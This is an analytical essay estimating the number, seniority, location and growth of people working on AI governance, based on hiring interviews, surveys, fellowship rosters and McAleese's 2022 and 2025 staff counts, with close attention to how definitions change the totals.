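In June 2023, Sam Clarke reported on interviews with a small, unspecified number of people who were hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All the organisations wanted people for policy development, which means working out concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do. Demand was high because opportunities to get policies adopted had become more frequent.

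Few people could do this work, partly because it requires two skills that rarely go together. Someone proposing that companies test their models before release must judge whether the rule would do more good than harm, and work out which agency would enforce it and what its staff would need. Clarke thought experience in or close to the institution concerned was very helpful for this, though not strictly necessary. People with that experience learn how decisions are made in practice, which may differ from the official procedure.

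Some interviewees found that junior researchers knew too few facts, including what powers different institutions have and how policymaking works. Clarke called this evidence anecdotal and said it applied only to some people. The evidence doesn't show how many junior researchers there were or how many of them had worked in government.

Defining seniority only by years spent in the field would reward knowledge of who is working on what within AI governance. Some hiring managers said in interviews that they thought juniors put too much effort into learning this, since newcomers could pick it up easily. The definition would rank a researcher with five years at an institute above a civil servant with fifteen years of drafting regulations, although the civil servant might be better at the work employers most wanted.

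Experience in one government may also be of little use in another. A reader of Clarke's findings noted that someone highly qualified for policy development in the UK could be badly underqualified for it in the US or China. The five GovAI researchers with government jobs, secondments or clerkships had served in four countries between them, and only one had worked for the US government. A single figure for "government experience" would not show these differences between countries.

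Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, collected more opinions through a survey for the Meta Coordination Forum 2023, a meeting of leaders of effective altruism organisations. The organisers asked 54 AI safety experts, and 19 (35%) replied. Eleven reported working on governance and eleven on technical safety, including three who worked on both.

When asked which groups should receive more outreach about AI safety, respondents as a whole put information security experts first. Among those who worked on governance, current policymakers came second, and promising doctoral students in machine learning tied for third with graduate students in policy. In their written answers, many respondents called for more senior people and more people whose expertise outsiders would recognise, including policymakers with technical knowledge.

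This supports Clarke's finding that experience in government was in demand. But the same governance specialists also wanted more students, so their answers do not show a simple preference for senior people. The question is also ambiguous, because outreach to a policymaker could mean recruiting her to an AI governance institute or persuading her to take the risks seriously in her current job. Only recruitment would add someone with government experience to an institute's staff.

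There were at most eleven governance respondents, so one or two different answers could have changed the order. Justen and colleagues also warned that the results reflect the views of experts well known to experienced staff at their organisation. Those experts may have been especially aware of a lack of outsiders with government careers, or may have known too few such people to judge.

### Fellows in government

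Several programmes paid for people with technical knowledge to work in or near the US government. Open Philanthropy published biographies of the 15 fellows in the first class of its Technology Policy Fellowship, who started their placements in summer 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, later took over the programme. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023), Horizon trains its fellows and helps them find placements of one or two years.

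The ten AI fellows are a small group, but their biographies date from the same summer as the counts. Seven went to think tanks, two to Congress and one to a federal agency. The number with government experience depends on whether earlier fellowships and the placement itself count.

| Rule for government experience | AI fellows who pass, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Paid government job before the placement | 1 |
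| Or an earlier fellowship in a government agency | 3 |
| Or the new placement, if it is in Congress or an agency | 5 |
| Or any placement under the programme | 10 |

The one person with an earlier government job had been a paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Two others had held fellowships at the Census Bureau and the National Science Foundation. The last row shows that counting a "policy fellowship" as government service without checking the host institution would credit a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a private think tank, with government experience.

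Seniority is no easier to decide, because someone with a long career can still be among the more junior people in an office. Open Philanthropy labelled three of the ten as junior fellows. The other seven included two people still finishing doctorates, a former senior director at the American Psychological Association and an astrophysicist who had been a senior engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia. The astrophysicist went to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, whose spokesperson later told Politico that the office's AI fellow always worked under senior aides.

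*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. They worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and one had come to a Senate office directly from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023) took the same number from Politico for a Fortune newsletter a few days later, so it is not a second count.

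Critics cited by Politico suspected that the fellows were steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from present harms. If they were right, most fellows would belong in a count of work on catastrophic risk. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that fellows held varied views. According to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks but did not expect any particular worldview.

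Neither account shows how the fellows spent their time, and the available examples are mixed. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's AI fellow had worked largely on policy related to a law that funds the chip industry and scientific research. One of the first ten AI fellows joined a project on equity in public technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Much of this work would not count under Hilton's definition.

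The same fellow can also appear on several lists or on none, because Horizon or Open Philanthropy pays the salary while the host provides the desk and assigns the work. One of the ten worked at CSET, and another had recently been on an AI team at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had held a fellowship at GovAI, so McAleese may already have counted both. He had no row for the two fellows in Congress.

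Adding all ten to McAleese's 86 would raise the total by 12%, to 96. That is a generous upper limit for this class, since it assumes that none of them were already among the 86 and that all of them worked full-time on catastrophic risk. They could have a larger effect on the share with government experience. If 20 of the 86 had worked in government, a number invented for illustration, that share would be 23%. Adding the ten fellows would raise it to 24% if only the three with earlier government work counted as having government experience, and to 31% if all ten did.

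Fellows also move between categories quickly. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow as full-time staff. Another fellow might return to a university after a year, with government experience that a list from 2022 would not include. A count should therefore give a date, list fellows separately, and record their experience before and after the placement.

TechCongress, which has placed technologists in Congress since 2015, was larger but less relevant. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) said it would reach its goal of placing 24 people in Congress that year. One of them worked for a House subcommittee on quantum computing and cybersecurity as well as AI research and standards. Because the programme covers all of technology policy, adding its 24 fellows to a governance count would mostly add people outside the definition.

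Some fellowships do not select for experience. The Horizon Fellowship requires no earlier policy work and has a junior track for recent graduates, according to its 2026 announcement. These terms are for a later class, but they fit the backgrounds of the first. Such programmes increase the number of people with government experience mainly by giving fellows that experience.

### Why a shortage does not give the share

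Employers were still asking for experienced people three years after Clarke's interviews. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, a 2026 job advertisement, says that much of what the field needs most is "experienced talent", such as research supervisors, research managers and policy advisers. GovAI thought such people often had the right skills but lacked knowledge of AI governance and a clear way into the field.

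The advertisement also suggests where the shortage lay. GovAI accepted around 0.5% of applicants to its fellowship, so plenty of people wanted to enter the field. Early-career jobs were already competitive in 2022, when AI Impacts chose its five new staff from more than 250 applicants.

A shortage of experienced people does not mean that most of the 2022 workforce was junior. A shortage is the difference between the number of experienced people employers want and the number they have, and it can grow while the experienced share of the workforce rises. Suppose a field of 100 people has 30 experienced people and needs 40. If it grows to 500 people, with 200 experienced and a need for 250, the shortage grows from 10 to 50 while the experienced share rises from 30% to 40%. With other numbers, the share could stay the same or fall.

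Employers also differed in whom they were short of. Clarke's interviewees wanted people who could develop policy, the governance specialists in the Forum survey put information security experts first, and GovAI's examples in 2026 included leaders of operations and communications. A former ministerial adviser might meet the first need but neither of the others. An organisation advertising for someone to recruit experienced people also has reason to stress how much the field needs them.

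Promotions also change the number of senior people. Alan Chan was a visiting scholar at GovAI in May 2024 and a senior research fellow there by 2026, and Valerie Belu went from research management associate to director of talent. A rule based on titles would reclassify both from junior to senior. Even an exact count of senior people in 2026 would therefore include some who were beginners in 2022, so it could not be used to estimate earlier numbers without the dates when people entered the field and were promoted.

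## Where the people worked

Neither Hilton nor McAleese broke down their counts by country or type of employer. McAleese's 2022 table allows a rough estimate of both breakdowns, because it names twelve organisations, most of which had one main office.

In January 2022 Clarke grouped part of the field into geographic hubs. He put OpenAI and Open Philanthropy in the San Francisco Bay Area, CSET in Washington, and DeepMind, GovAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in the UK. One of his readers described the Center on Long-Term Risk as London-based, and Leverhulme belongs to the University of Cambridge. Clarke did not place AI Impacts, Epoch or the Future of Life Institute, so putting AI Impacts' 3 FTE in the Bay Area is an assumption. Rethink Priorities had remote staff.

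| Place | Organisations (FTE) | Total | Share | Sum of McAleese's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | DeepMind (10), GovAI (10), Center on Long-Term Risk (5), Leverhulme (4), Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (3) | 32 | 37% | 16–62 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | OpenAI (10), Open Philanthropy (5), AI Impacts (3) | 18 | 21% | 5–45 |
| Washington | CSET (10) | 10 | 12% | 5–40 |
| Distributed or unplaced | Other (10), Rethink Priorities (8), Epoch (4), Future of Life Institute (4) | 26 | 30% | 15–56 |
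| **Total** | | **86** | **100%** | **41–203** |

In the UK, about 15 people worked in London, 10 in Oxford and 7 in Cambridge. A later post, *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the main centres of AI safety talent. The post also covers technical researchers, so it is only a loose check on the table.

### How easily the totals move

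All 10 FTE in the Washington figure come from CSET, the organisation whose number McAleese and Mauricio disputed. Mauricio's figure would reduce the city's total to 3, while counting all 35 people in McAleese's wider description of CSET would put Washington ahead of the whole UK.

The company estimates affect the totals for other places nearly as much. Using McAleese's original estimates of 5 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind lowers the UK total to 27 and the Bay Area total to 13.

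The UK leads the US by only 32 people to 28, and the US would be ahead if it had at least five more of the 26 unplaced people than the UK did. *EA Survey 2022 Geography* makes this plausible, since the US had by far the most respondents and the UK came second. But the survey covers the whole effective altruism movement, and British respondents gave longtermist causes such as AI risk a higher relative priority than Americans did. The UK's share of governance staff may therefore have been larger than its share of the movement.

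An organisation's legal address also doesn't show where its staff worked. Rethink Priorities is a US corporation, but its staff work remotely from 15 countries, according to its careers page. That page is more recent than McAleese's count, but Rethink Priorities was already offering all its new posts as remote when it set out its plans for 2023. Assigning its 8 FTE to the US based only on its registration would give the US 36 people and the UK 32.

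GovAI's 2025 staff page presents the same problem. It describes a US non-profit that owns a British subsidiary, and applying that structure to 2022 would move another 10 people from the UK count to the US count. The page also lists affiliates at universities in Lahore and Syracuse and in the office of the president of Finland, none of whom belong in a total for Oxford.

Risto Uuk was the Future of Life Institute's head of EU policy by 2025, according to the byline of Uuk and Tamkivi (2025), *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*. This is a reason not to assign all four of the institute's people in 2022 to one American city, although it does not show where they worked that year.

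### Companies, universities and non-profits

The same 86 FTE can also be sorted by employer.

| Employer | Organisations | FTE | Share | Sum of McAleese's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | GovAI, Rethink Priorities, Center on Long-Term Risk, Epoch, Future of Life Institute, AI Impacts | 34 | 40% | 22–61 |
| AI companies | OpenAI, DeepMind | 20 | 23% | 2–40 |
| Universities | CSET, Leverhulme, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 17 | 20% | 10–57 |
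| Funders | Open Philanthropy | 5 | 6% | 2–15 |
| Unknown | Other | 10 | 12% | 5–30 |
| Governments | None listed | 0 | 0% | None given |

The company total is the least reliable of the totals for the named groups, because McAleese had low confidence in both of its estimates. It also covers only companies in the US and the UK. The Chinese technology company Tencent had a research institute that worked on AI governance, but Tencent is not in the table.

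CSET is part of Georgetown University, though much of its work resembles that of a Washington think tank. Counting it as a non-profit would leave only 7 people at universities. A few years earlier, McAleese might have counted GovAI under universities, because it began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021. That would have put 27 people at universities and 24 at non-profits. An increase in non-profit staff between 2020 and 2022 could therefore come partly from GovAI's change in legal status.

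Open Philanthropy is also hard to classify, because Clarke listed it under both strategy research and field-building. Its five people may have divided their time between studying AI policy and paying others to study it. AI Watch left funders out, and doing the same here would lower the total from 86 to 81.

McAleese listed no government bodies. Clarke included the US government in his Washington hub and the British government in his UK hub, but did not say how many officials he meant. Adding those officials would raise the shares of Washington and the UK and reduce that of the Bay Area, where the listed employers were two non-profits and a company.

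### Why location matters for policy work

A researcher can study the theory of AI risk from almost anywhere, but advising on a law depends on knowing the institution that will pass it. This helps explain why an expert in one country's policy may be underqualified in another, as a reader of Clarke's 2023 interviews noted. According to Clarke's overview, people who develop policy spend much of their time in meetings, learning who has authority over a decision, what those people care about and what other parties want. A think-tank analyst who knows which British civil servant to call about testing AI models would have to learn whom to call in Washington.

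Citizenship requirements also limit where people can work, whatever their training, so extra researchers in London can't fill a shortage in Washington or Beijing. A European who wants to influence US policy from inside the government would first need an employer willing to sponsor a visa, and then perhaps six to ten years to become a citizen. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* notes that US security clearances require citizenship, and that close ties with China can rule out even some Americans. It also says that government-affiliated Chinese think tanks would probably require Chinese citizenship.

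People in different hubs also saw the problem differently. According to Clarke, those in the Bay Area focused more on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. People in the UK worried about a wider range of sources of existential risk, and those in Washington focused on developing US policy and getting it adopted. A field of 86 people could therefore do quite different work depending on whether most of them were in San Francisco or Washington.

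Where people work does not always show which government they are trying to influence. In 2023, for example, Rethink Priorities wanted to hire people to work on US regulation and on relations between China and the West, and they could live almost anywhere. Measuring how much attention each government received would require recording each person's subject as well as their city.

### Washington and Brussels

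McAleese's table seems to have missed some people in Washington. 80,000 Hours' 2021 guide to China-related careers recommended CSET, the Center for a New American Security and the Brookings Institution to people who wanted to analyse Chinese AI. The last two, both Washington think tanks, have no row in the table. Most of their staff worked on other subjects, and an analyst of Chinese AI might have no interest in existential risk, so the table may have missed only a few people there.

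The first class of Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellows included nine AI fellows outside CSET. If all nine had worked full-time on catastrophic risk in Washington, they would have raised the city's total from 10 to 19. Even three would have raised it by 30%, so the original figure of 10 is not very reliable.

The allocation gives no total for Brussels, although the European Union was writing its AI Act at the time. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and by January 2022 a compromise text from the Council of the EU had mentioned general-purpose AI systems for the first time. A forum post from that period, *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance*, put the number of effective altruists working on EU AI governance at about 5 full-time equivalents.

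The five people are not named, and the figure is given as a reason to join them, since the next person could be unusually valuable. Some of the five may already be in McAleese's table, because an organisation with its main office elsewhere can employ someone in Brussels. If none are, adding them would raise his total from 86 to 91.

The estimate leaves out everyone who worked on the AI Act without belonging to the movement. Counting them would be difficult even with access to staff lists, because many EU jobs involve several laws at once. According to the post, parliamentary assistants and diplomats handle their files in parallel, while Commission staff and lobbyists tend to move from one to the next. An assistant who divides her time equally between five files, including the AI Act, contributes at most 0.2 FTE, and it would take 25 assistants like her to match the five effective altruists.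 A Commission official might instead work on the Act for a whole year and then leave the field, so the total would depend a good deal on the month of the count.

Brussels may also matter more than its headcount suggests, because companies sometimes follow EU rules in other markets and foreign governments copy them. The post calls this the Brussels Effect. It also notes that the EU has a weak position in AI development and a small role in military research, which would make Brussels less important. Both arguments affect how serious a gap of a few FTE would be.

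### China

McAleese's 2022 table lists no Chinese organisations, but the true number of people working in the field in China was almost certainly above zero. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, interest in AI safety there began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Concordia AI describes itself in *AI Safety in China #1* as a Beijing-based social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. McAleese's 2025 list gives its founding year as 2020 and its size as 8 FTE. It may have been smaller in 2022, but it fits his definition at least as well as several of the Western organisations he included.

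Institutes close to the Chinese state are a larger source of uncertainty. As of 2021, 80,000 Hours listed seven Chinese institutes doing AI-related work and thought five were likely to be closer to policymaking. They included the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a government ministry, and three centres at Tsinghua University. Some of their researchers would count under a broad definition of AI governance, but no one has published an estimate of how many worked on catastrophic risk.

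The updated guide, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, lists eight institutes as of 2026 and says they have thousands of members. It also repeats an older guess that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance. If both are right, most of the members don't work full-time on AI governance. But even a small fraction could matter. As a hypothetical example, if such institutes had 3,000 members in 2022 and 1% worked full-time on catastrophic risk, China would have had 30 FTE, nearly as many as the UK. The real fraction could be close to zero.

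80,000 Hours estimated how many people worked on coordination between China and the West. It guessed that they made up less than 10% of the 1,000 people it estimated were in the field, or fewer than 100, but then concluded that there were "only around 100", treating an upper limit as an estimate. It based this on a count from October 2021, when 3 of the 60 staff, affiliates and research fellows at GovAI and the Partnership on AI, an organisation in the Bay Area, worked on topics related to China. That share, 5%, would be 50 people in a field of 1,000 but about 4 in a field of 86.

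The estimate cannot be used to work out how many people worked in China. The 100 would include a researcher in Oxford who studies Chinese AI policy but not an adviser in Beijing who works only on domestic rules.

### What English-language lists miss

McAleese used English websites and Google Scholar labels, which would make it very hard to find a policy adviser who writes only in Chinese for a ministry. Translation does not make up for this. 80,000 Hours cites the researcher Jeff Ding, who found that Western coverage of AI developments was quickly translated for Chinese readers, but not the other way around.

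A year later, in October 2023, Concordia published a report of about 160 pages on AI safety in China. Its summary, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), says that international understanding of the subject "remains limited". Concordia had an interest in saying so because it offers to improve that understanding, but the empty rows in the headcounts support the claim.

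Counting people through personal networks can also put them in the wrong country. GovAI's 2025 page lists Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, as an affiliate. Counting everyone on that page at GovAI's main office would place him in the UK and leave the count for China at zero.

The count probably also misses people in Japan, South Korea, India and other countries where officials and academics publish in their own languages. Respondents to the 2022 EA Survey came from every continent except Antarctica, but a policy researcher in Seoul with no link to the movement would have had little reason to take it, and would not appear on the staff lists of the twelve organisations. The absence of such researchers from the 86 is therefore not evidence of how many there were.

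## Measuring growth after ChatGPT

McAleese counted 86 FTE of non-technical AI safety work in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 489 FTE in September 2025. These totals imply growth of about 78% a year, but the second list is much wider and includes organisations that already existed in September 2022 but weren't on the first list. Allowing for them lowers the rate to perhaps 50% a year. The organisations he counted both times grew by about 30% a year.

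### Dividing the 489

The table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has 45 organisations, including all twelve named in the 2022 table. McAleese dated another 20 to 2023 or later, and the remaining 13 were older but missing from the 2022 table.

| Organisations | Number | FTE in 2022 | FTE in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in both tables | 12 | 76 | 166 |
| Dated 2023 or later | 20 | 0 | 195 |
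| Older, but absent from the 2022 table | 13 | Not counted | 128 |
| "Other" row | None | 10 | Not included |
| **Total** | **45** | **86** | **489** |

The twelve organisations in both tables added 90 FTE, including 67 at GovAI (10 to 40), Leverhulme (4 to 25) and Epoch (4 to 20). Rethink Priorities fell from 8 to 5. Five organisations have the same figure at both dates, including OpenAI and DeepMind with 10 each. McAleese had low confidence in both company figures in 2022, so the lack of change is weak evidence that their policy teams stayed the same size.

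AI Impacts also has 3 FTE in both tables, although it had about seven staff in December 2022. If McAleese's figures are right, it must have grown just after the first count and shrunk before the second, changes that two counts three years apart cannot show.

The largest organisations dated 2023 or later are the European AI Office (50 FTE), the governance side of the UK's AI Security Institute (25) and Pause AI, a campaign group (20). Eleven of the 20 organisations have five FTE or fewer. Government bodies account for 85 of the 195 FTE.

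The 13 older organisations include The Future Society (18 FTE), the AI Objectives Institute (16), and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute (15 each). McAleese gave founding dates between 2014 and 2021 for all four. The Leverhulme staff member who disputed his own centre's figure expected similar overcounts for other broad groups, and gave the Ada Lovelace Institute as an example.

### Choosing a growth rate

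Over three years, the annual growth rate is:

(FTE in 2025 ÷ FTE in 2022)^(1/3) − 1

The answer depends mainly on what the 13 older organisations were doing in 2022.

| Comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 86 | 489 | 78% |
| Older organisations grew as fast as the twelve | 145 | 489 | 50% |
| Older organisations already had all 128 FTE | 214 | 489 | 32% |
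| The twelve organisations only | 76 | 166 | 30% |
| The twelve, with Leverhulme cut to a quarter | 76 | 147 | 25% |

The 78% figure is correct only if nobody at the 13 older organisations worked on catastrophic risk in 2022, but some people there almost certainly did. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for example, was already expanding.

The 32% rate depends on the opposite assumption, that these organisations did not grow at all in three years while the other twelve more than doubled. It also includes the 10 people in the "Other" row, some of whom may have worked at one of the 13. Excluding those 10 raises the rate to 34%.

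More plausibly, the older organisations grew at about the same pace as the twelve. They would then have had 59 FTE in 2022, giving a total of 145 and growth of 50% a year. If each of the 13 instead started with one person and grew linearly to its 2025 size, they would have had a similar number in 2022, 61 FTE.

The 30% is a matched comparison. It uses only organisations counted at both dates, so a longer list cannot inflate it. But it leaves out the 195 FTE at organisations dated 2023 or later, which make up 40% of the 2025 total. If a field had ten institutes of ten people each in 2022, and ten more of the same size opened by 2025, the field would have doubled but a matched comparison would show no growth.

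Matched comparisons can also overstate growth, because they exclude organisations that close and so miss the jobs lost there. None of the twelve had closed by 2025, so this did not affect McAleese's figures.

The matched growth rate is reliable only if both estimates count people the same way. Leverhulme's rise from 4 to 25 probably reflects a looser definition more than new staff, and counting only a quarter of the 25 lowers the rate to 25% a year. GovAI may have a similar problem. McAleese was looking for researchers in 2022, but GovAI's staff lists from 2024 and 2026 suggest that his figure of 40 for 2025 includes other staff. If GovAI had about 25 researchers in 2025, and Leverhulme's figure is also cut to a quarter, the twelve organizations grew by about 20% a year.

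Correcting the 2022 figures would instead raise the matched rate, to 38% if Mauricio's lower estimates are used, which put the twelve organisations at about 63 FTE. But a consistent comparison would also need 2025 figures based on his stricter definition, and nobody has published any.

### Whether growth sped up in 2023

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese plotted the number of non-technical organisations and FTE for each year from 2010 to 2025. He saw an acceleration around 2023, but also thought a straight line fitted the whole period well. ChatGPT is a plausible explanation for the acceleration.

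His curve cannot support that conclusion, because he had no staff numbers for most of those years and used each organisation's 2025 figure for every year since its founding. The curve therefore counts 40 people at GovAI from 2018 onwards and 20 at Epoch from 2022. The organisations dated 2022 or earlier add up to 294 FTE for 2022, more than three times the 86 he counted at the time.

Rebuilding the model from the published table shows where the bend in the curve comes from.

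| Year | FTE at organisations dated to that year | Model's total | Increase on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 68 | 182 | 60% |
| 2019 | 30 | 212 | 16% |
| 2020 | 15 | 227 | 7% |
| 2021 | 26 | 253 | 11% |
| 2022 | 41 | 294 | 16% |
| 2023 | 88 | 382 | 30% |
| 2024 | 96 | 478 | 25% |
| 2025, to September | 11 | 489 | 2% |

The number of people added each year doubled in 2023. Percentage growth was much higher in 2018, mainly because all 40 of GovAI's people are counted as joining that year. The dates are open to question, though. GovAI says it has pursued its mission since 2016, and moving its 40 people back two years would flatten the jump in 2018. The figure for 2025 is small partly because the year is incomplete and it takes time to notice new organisations.

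The model also misses recent growth at older organisations. For example, it counts everyone GovAI hired between 2022 and 2025 in the total for 2018. It therefore shows the field growing by only 18% a year after 2022. One reader on LessWrong, a forum where McAleese also published the count, thought that governance seemed to be growing even more slowly than technical safety, "even in the last 3 years". McAleese's two direct counts suggest that governance grew faster. Technical staff rose from 277 to 604 FTE, or 30% a year, compared with the 50% estimated above for governance, though the technical list also became wider.

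McAleese also described his linear models as showing growth of about 30% a year for non-technical work. A straight line has no constant percentage rate, since adding 40 people doubles a field of 40 but increases a field of 400 by 10%. The figure is the compound annual rate from the model's 10 FTE in 2010 to its 489 in 2025. Those 10 are DeepMind's 2025 policy staff, counted from the year the company was founded, so the figure agrees with the matched rate of 30% only by coincidence.

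McAleese suggested it might be more realistic to start each organisation with one person and add staff steadily, much as he had done in 2022. Applying this method to the governance table gives 158 FTE in 2022 and 210 in 2023. Of the 331 FTE added after 2022, 279 then fall in the last two years, because every new organisation must grow from one person to its full size by 2025. In both models, the date of the surge depends on the assumption about how organisations grow.

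The starting dates are better evidence. McAleese's governance table lists two organisations that started in 2020, two in 2021, four in 2022, seven in 2023 and eleven in 2024. This is a clear increase, and it does not depend on how many people each organisation employed. It probably overstates the change somewhat, because the table has no column for closures, so any organisation that opened in 2019 and closed in 2022 is missing. The eleven for 2024 also include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which McAleese's technical table lists as founded in 2000.

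### Staff numbers from late 2022 to 2024

Comparing dated staff lists is one way to measure growth without a model. GovAI has published more of these lists than most organisations in the table, and reports the size of its Seasonal Fellowship, a three-month programme for people new to the field.

| Year | Fellows during the year | Researchers | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | About 10 | Unknown |
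| 2023 | 24 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 | 37 | 17 | 8 |
| 2026 | 120–140 | 28 | 32 |

McAleese estimated the figure of 10 researchers for 2022. The staff figures for 2024 come from GovAI's May 2024 list, and those for 2026 come from its current team page. Both include researchers on one-year posts.

An increase from 10 researchers in September 2022 to 17 in May 2024 is growth of about 37% a year. But McAleese's range for 2022 was 5 to 15, and the annual rate is 108% starting from 5 and 8% starting from 15. This uncertainty makes the growth rate almost useless, even for an institute that publishes a list of its staff.

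The 17 also include some people who worked mainly elsewhere. Robert Trager directed a separate AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, and Anton Korinek was a professor at the University of Virginia. Lennart Heim had already moved to RAND, an American research organisation, and stayed on the list as an adjunct fellow. Without these three, 14 people remain, of whom nine were scholars on one-year posts.

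GovAI's permanent staff grew less than its fellowship did. Between the start of 2023 and early 2024, it named five new employees and three who left. Four of the five worked in operations, hiring or research management, and the fifth was Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on the effects of automation on jobs. Over roughly the same period it hosted 13 Research Scholars, so most of the new research capacity came from temporary posts.

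The number of fellows doubled from 12 to 24 in 2023, but each stayed for only three months, so the increase over a year was from 3 FTE to 6. Hilton would not have counted people in training, so under his rule the extra fellows add nothing until they find jobs. Some found them quickly, and GovAI reported that fellows had gone on to full-time posts at the UK's AI Safety Institute, RAND, AI Now, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

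Demand for people to work on AI governance rose during 2023 because governments suddenly needed them. Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit and set up its AI Safety Institute, the US president issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union was close to passing the AI Act. GovAI saw more openings for governance jobs than ever before. Openings are an early sign of growth, but they add no one to the field until they are filled.

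Staffing at the new government bodies is harder to measure. McAleese put the UK institute at 50 technical and 25 governance FTE in 2025, and his model counts all 75 from 2023 onward. The institute, now known as AISI, says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. That figure covers several years of hiring and excludes governance staff, so it doesn't show how many policy staff the institute had in its first months.

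A rough estimate for the end of 2023 is 122 to 203 FTE. If the twelve organisations in both tables grew smoothly at 30% a year, they had about 105 FTE by December 2023, and the "Other" row brings this to 115. The seven organisations that McAleese dated to 2023 had 88 FTE by 2025. Adding them gives 122 if each still had only one person at the end of 2023, and 203 if they had already reached their 2025 size.

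By this estimate, the field as McAleese defined it in 2022, plus its new organisations, had between 120 and 200 FTE at the end of 2023. Including the 13 older organisations, if they grew at the same rate, would add about 80 to both ends of the range. The calculation assumes steady growth between 2022 and 2025, so it cannot show whether hiring jumped in the months after ChatGPT.

### New people, job changes and new labels

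A new post at one organisation may go to someone who already worked in the field. Heim, for example, joined GovAI's winter fellowship with little experience, became a Research Scholar and then a staff researcher, and left about two years later to lead a technical governance team at RAND. He joined the field when he became a fellow or a scholar, depending on the definition, so his move to RAND added nobody unless GovAI replaced him with a newcomer.

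A comparison of total staff correctly handles moves between organisations on the list. If a researcher leaves GovAI for a new institute and GovAI does not replace her, the total stays the same, but a matched comparison would show a loss because it excludes the new institute. If GovAI replaces her with someone new to the field, the field has grown by one, but the matched comparison shows no change. The matched rate therefore understates the field's growth when established institutes train staff for new ones.

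When people move to organisations that aren't in McAleese's governance table, they appear to have left the field. The table has no row for RAND, where Heim and at least one former GovAI scholar went, or for Demos, a British think tank where another former scholar leads a team. A third scholar founded an organisation for talks between American and Chinese researchers, which could have its own row. The table also leaves out Anthropic, which hired two of the three staff who left GovAI in this period. One of them became chief of staff to Anthropic's president, a job that may or may not count as governance.

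Secondments can lead to double counting. For example, GovAI seconded staff to a British ministry in 2023, and a count that combined GovAI's staff page with a list of the ministry's AI team would include them twice.

The count can also grow without anyone changing what they do. A Commission official who spent 2022 drafting the AI Act would not have appeared in McAleese's first table. If she moved to the European AI Office in 2024 and kept working on the same law, she would appear in the second table as one new FTE. A civil servant who transferred to the UK institute from another department would also appear as a new FTE.

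Nobody has published how many staff of the new government bodies were already doing relevant work in 2022. If half of their 85 FTE were, the starting total would rise from 145 to about 188, and growth would fall from 50% to 38% a year. The new posts may matter a good deal even if people already in the field fill them, because an official with a mandate to supervise AI companies can do things she could not do before.

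The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also changed category. McAleese's technical table lists it with 10 FTE and records it as closing in 2024, while his governance table lists it as starting that year with 5 FTE working on advocacy. A count of governance alone would show 5 new FTE, though some of those people may have worked at the institute for years.

Much of the rise in Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" is probably due to more researchers using the label. McAleese found about 45 such profiles in 2022 and more than 300 by 2025, which he took as evidence that the field had grown. The number grew about 88% a year, even faster than his published totals. At the matched rate of 30% a year, the 45 profiles would have become about 100.

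Some of the other 200 profiles belong to people outside the small field that the "AI governance" tag used to describe. After ChatGPT, a law professor who had written about data protection for a decade had good reason to add the tag to her profile, and so did researchers who study how companies comply with the AI Act. Tagged profiles also tend to accumulate, because few people remove a tag when they change subject. The rise is good evidence of wider academic interest, but it is little help in measuring full-time work on catastrophic risk.

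### Figures since the 2025 count

By 2026, GovAI's fellowship took 60 to 70 people twice a year, according to a GovAI job advertisement. That is at least ten times as many as in 2022. The 120 to 140 fellows a year amount to 30–35 FTE, more than the 28 researchers on GovAI's team page.

Interest in the fellowship grew faster than the number of places. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* says applications had risen more than a hundredfold in three years. At an acceptance rate of 0.5%, a group of 60 to 70 fellows implies 12,000 to 14,000 applications. Neither figure measures the size of the workforce, because one person can apply several times and nearly all applicants are rejected.

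GovAI's team page listed 60 staff in 2026, up from 25 in May 2024. Researchers rose from 17 to 28, while other staff rose from 8 to 32. The other staff include research managers, a policy adviser, a lawyer, and people who run events, hiring and offices. Using total staff to estimate growth in researchers would give 140% over about two years instead of 65%. McAleese's count could contain the same error wherever he used a whole team page.

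For the field as a whole, several later totals are in circulation, and they cover different groups of people.

| Figure | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| About 500 | Non-technical FTE at organisations McAleese listed in 2025 |
| About 1,100 | All FTE, technical and non-technical, at his listed organisations |
| Around 1,000 | People working on AI alignment and control |
| A few thousand | People focused on the most important risks from advanced AI |

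The last two come from 80,000 Hours. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives "a few thousand" as the number of people working on a wide set of dangers, including loss of control, small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, and conflict between great powers. 80,000 Hours again treats McAleese's 1,100 as a likely undercount, but gives no list to support its larger figure.

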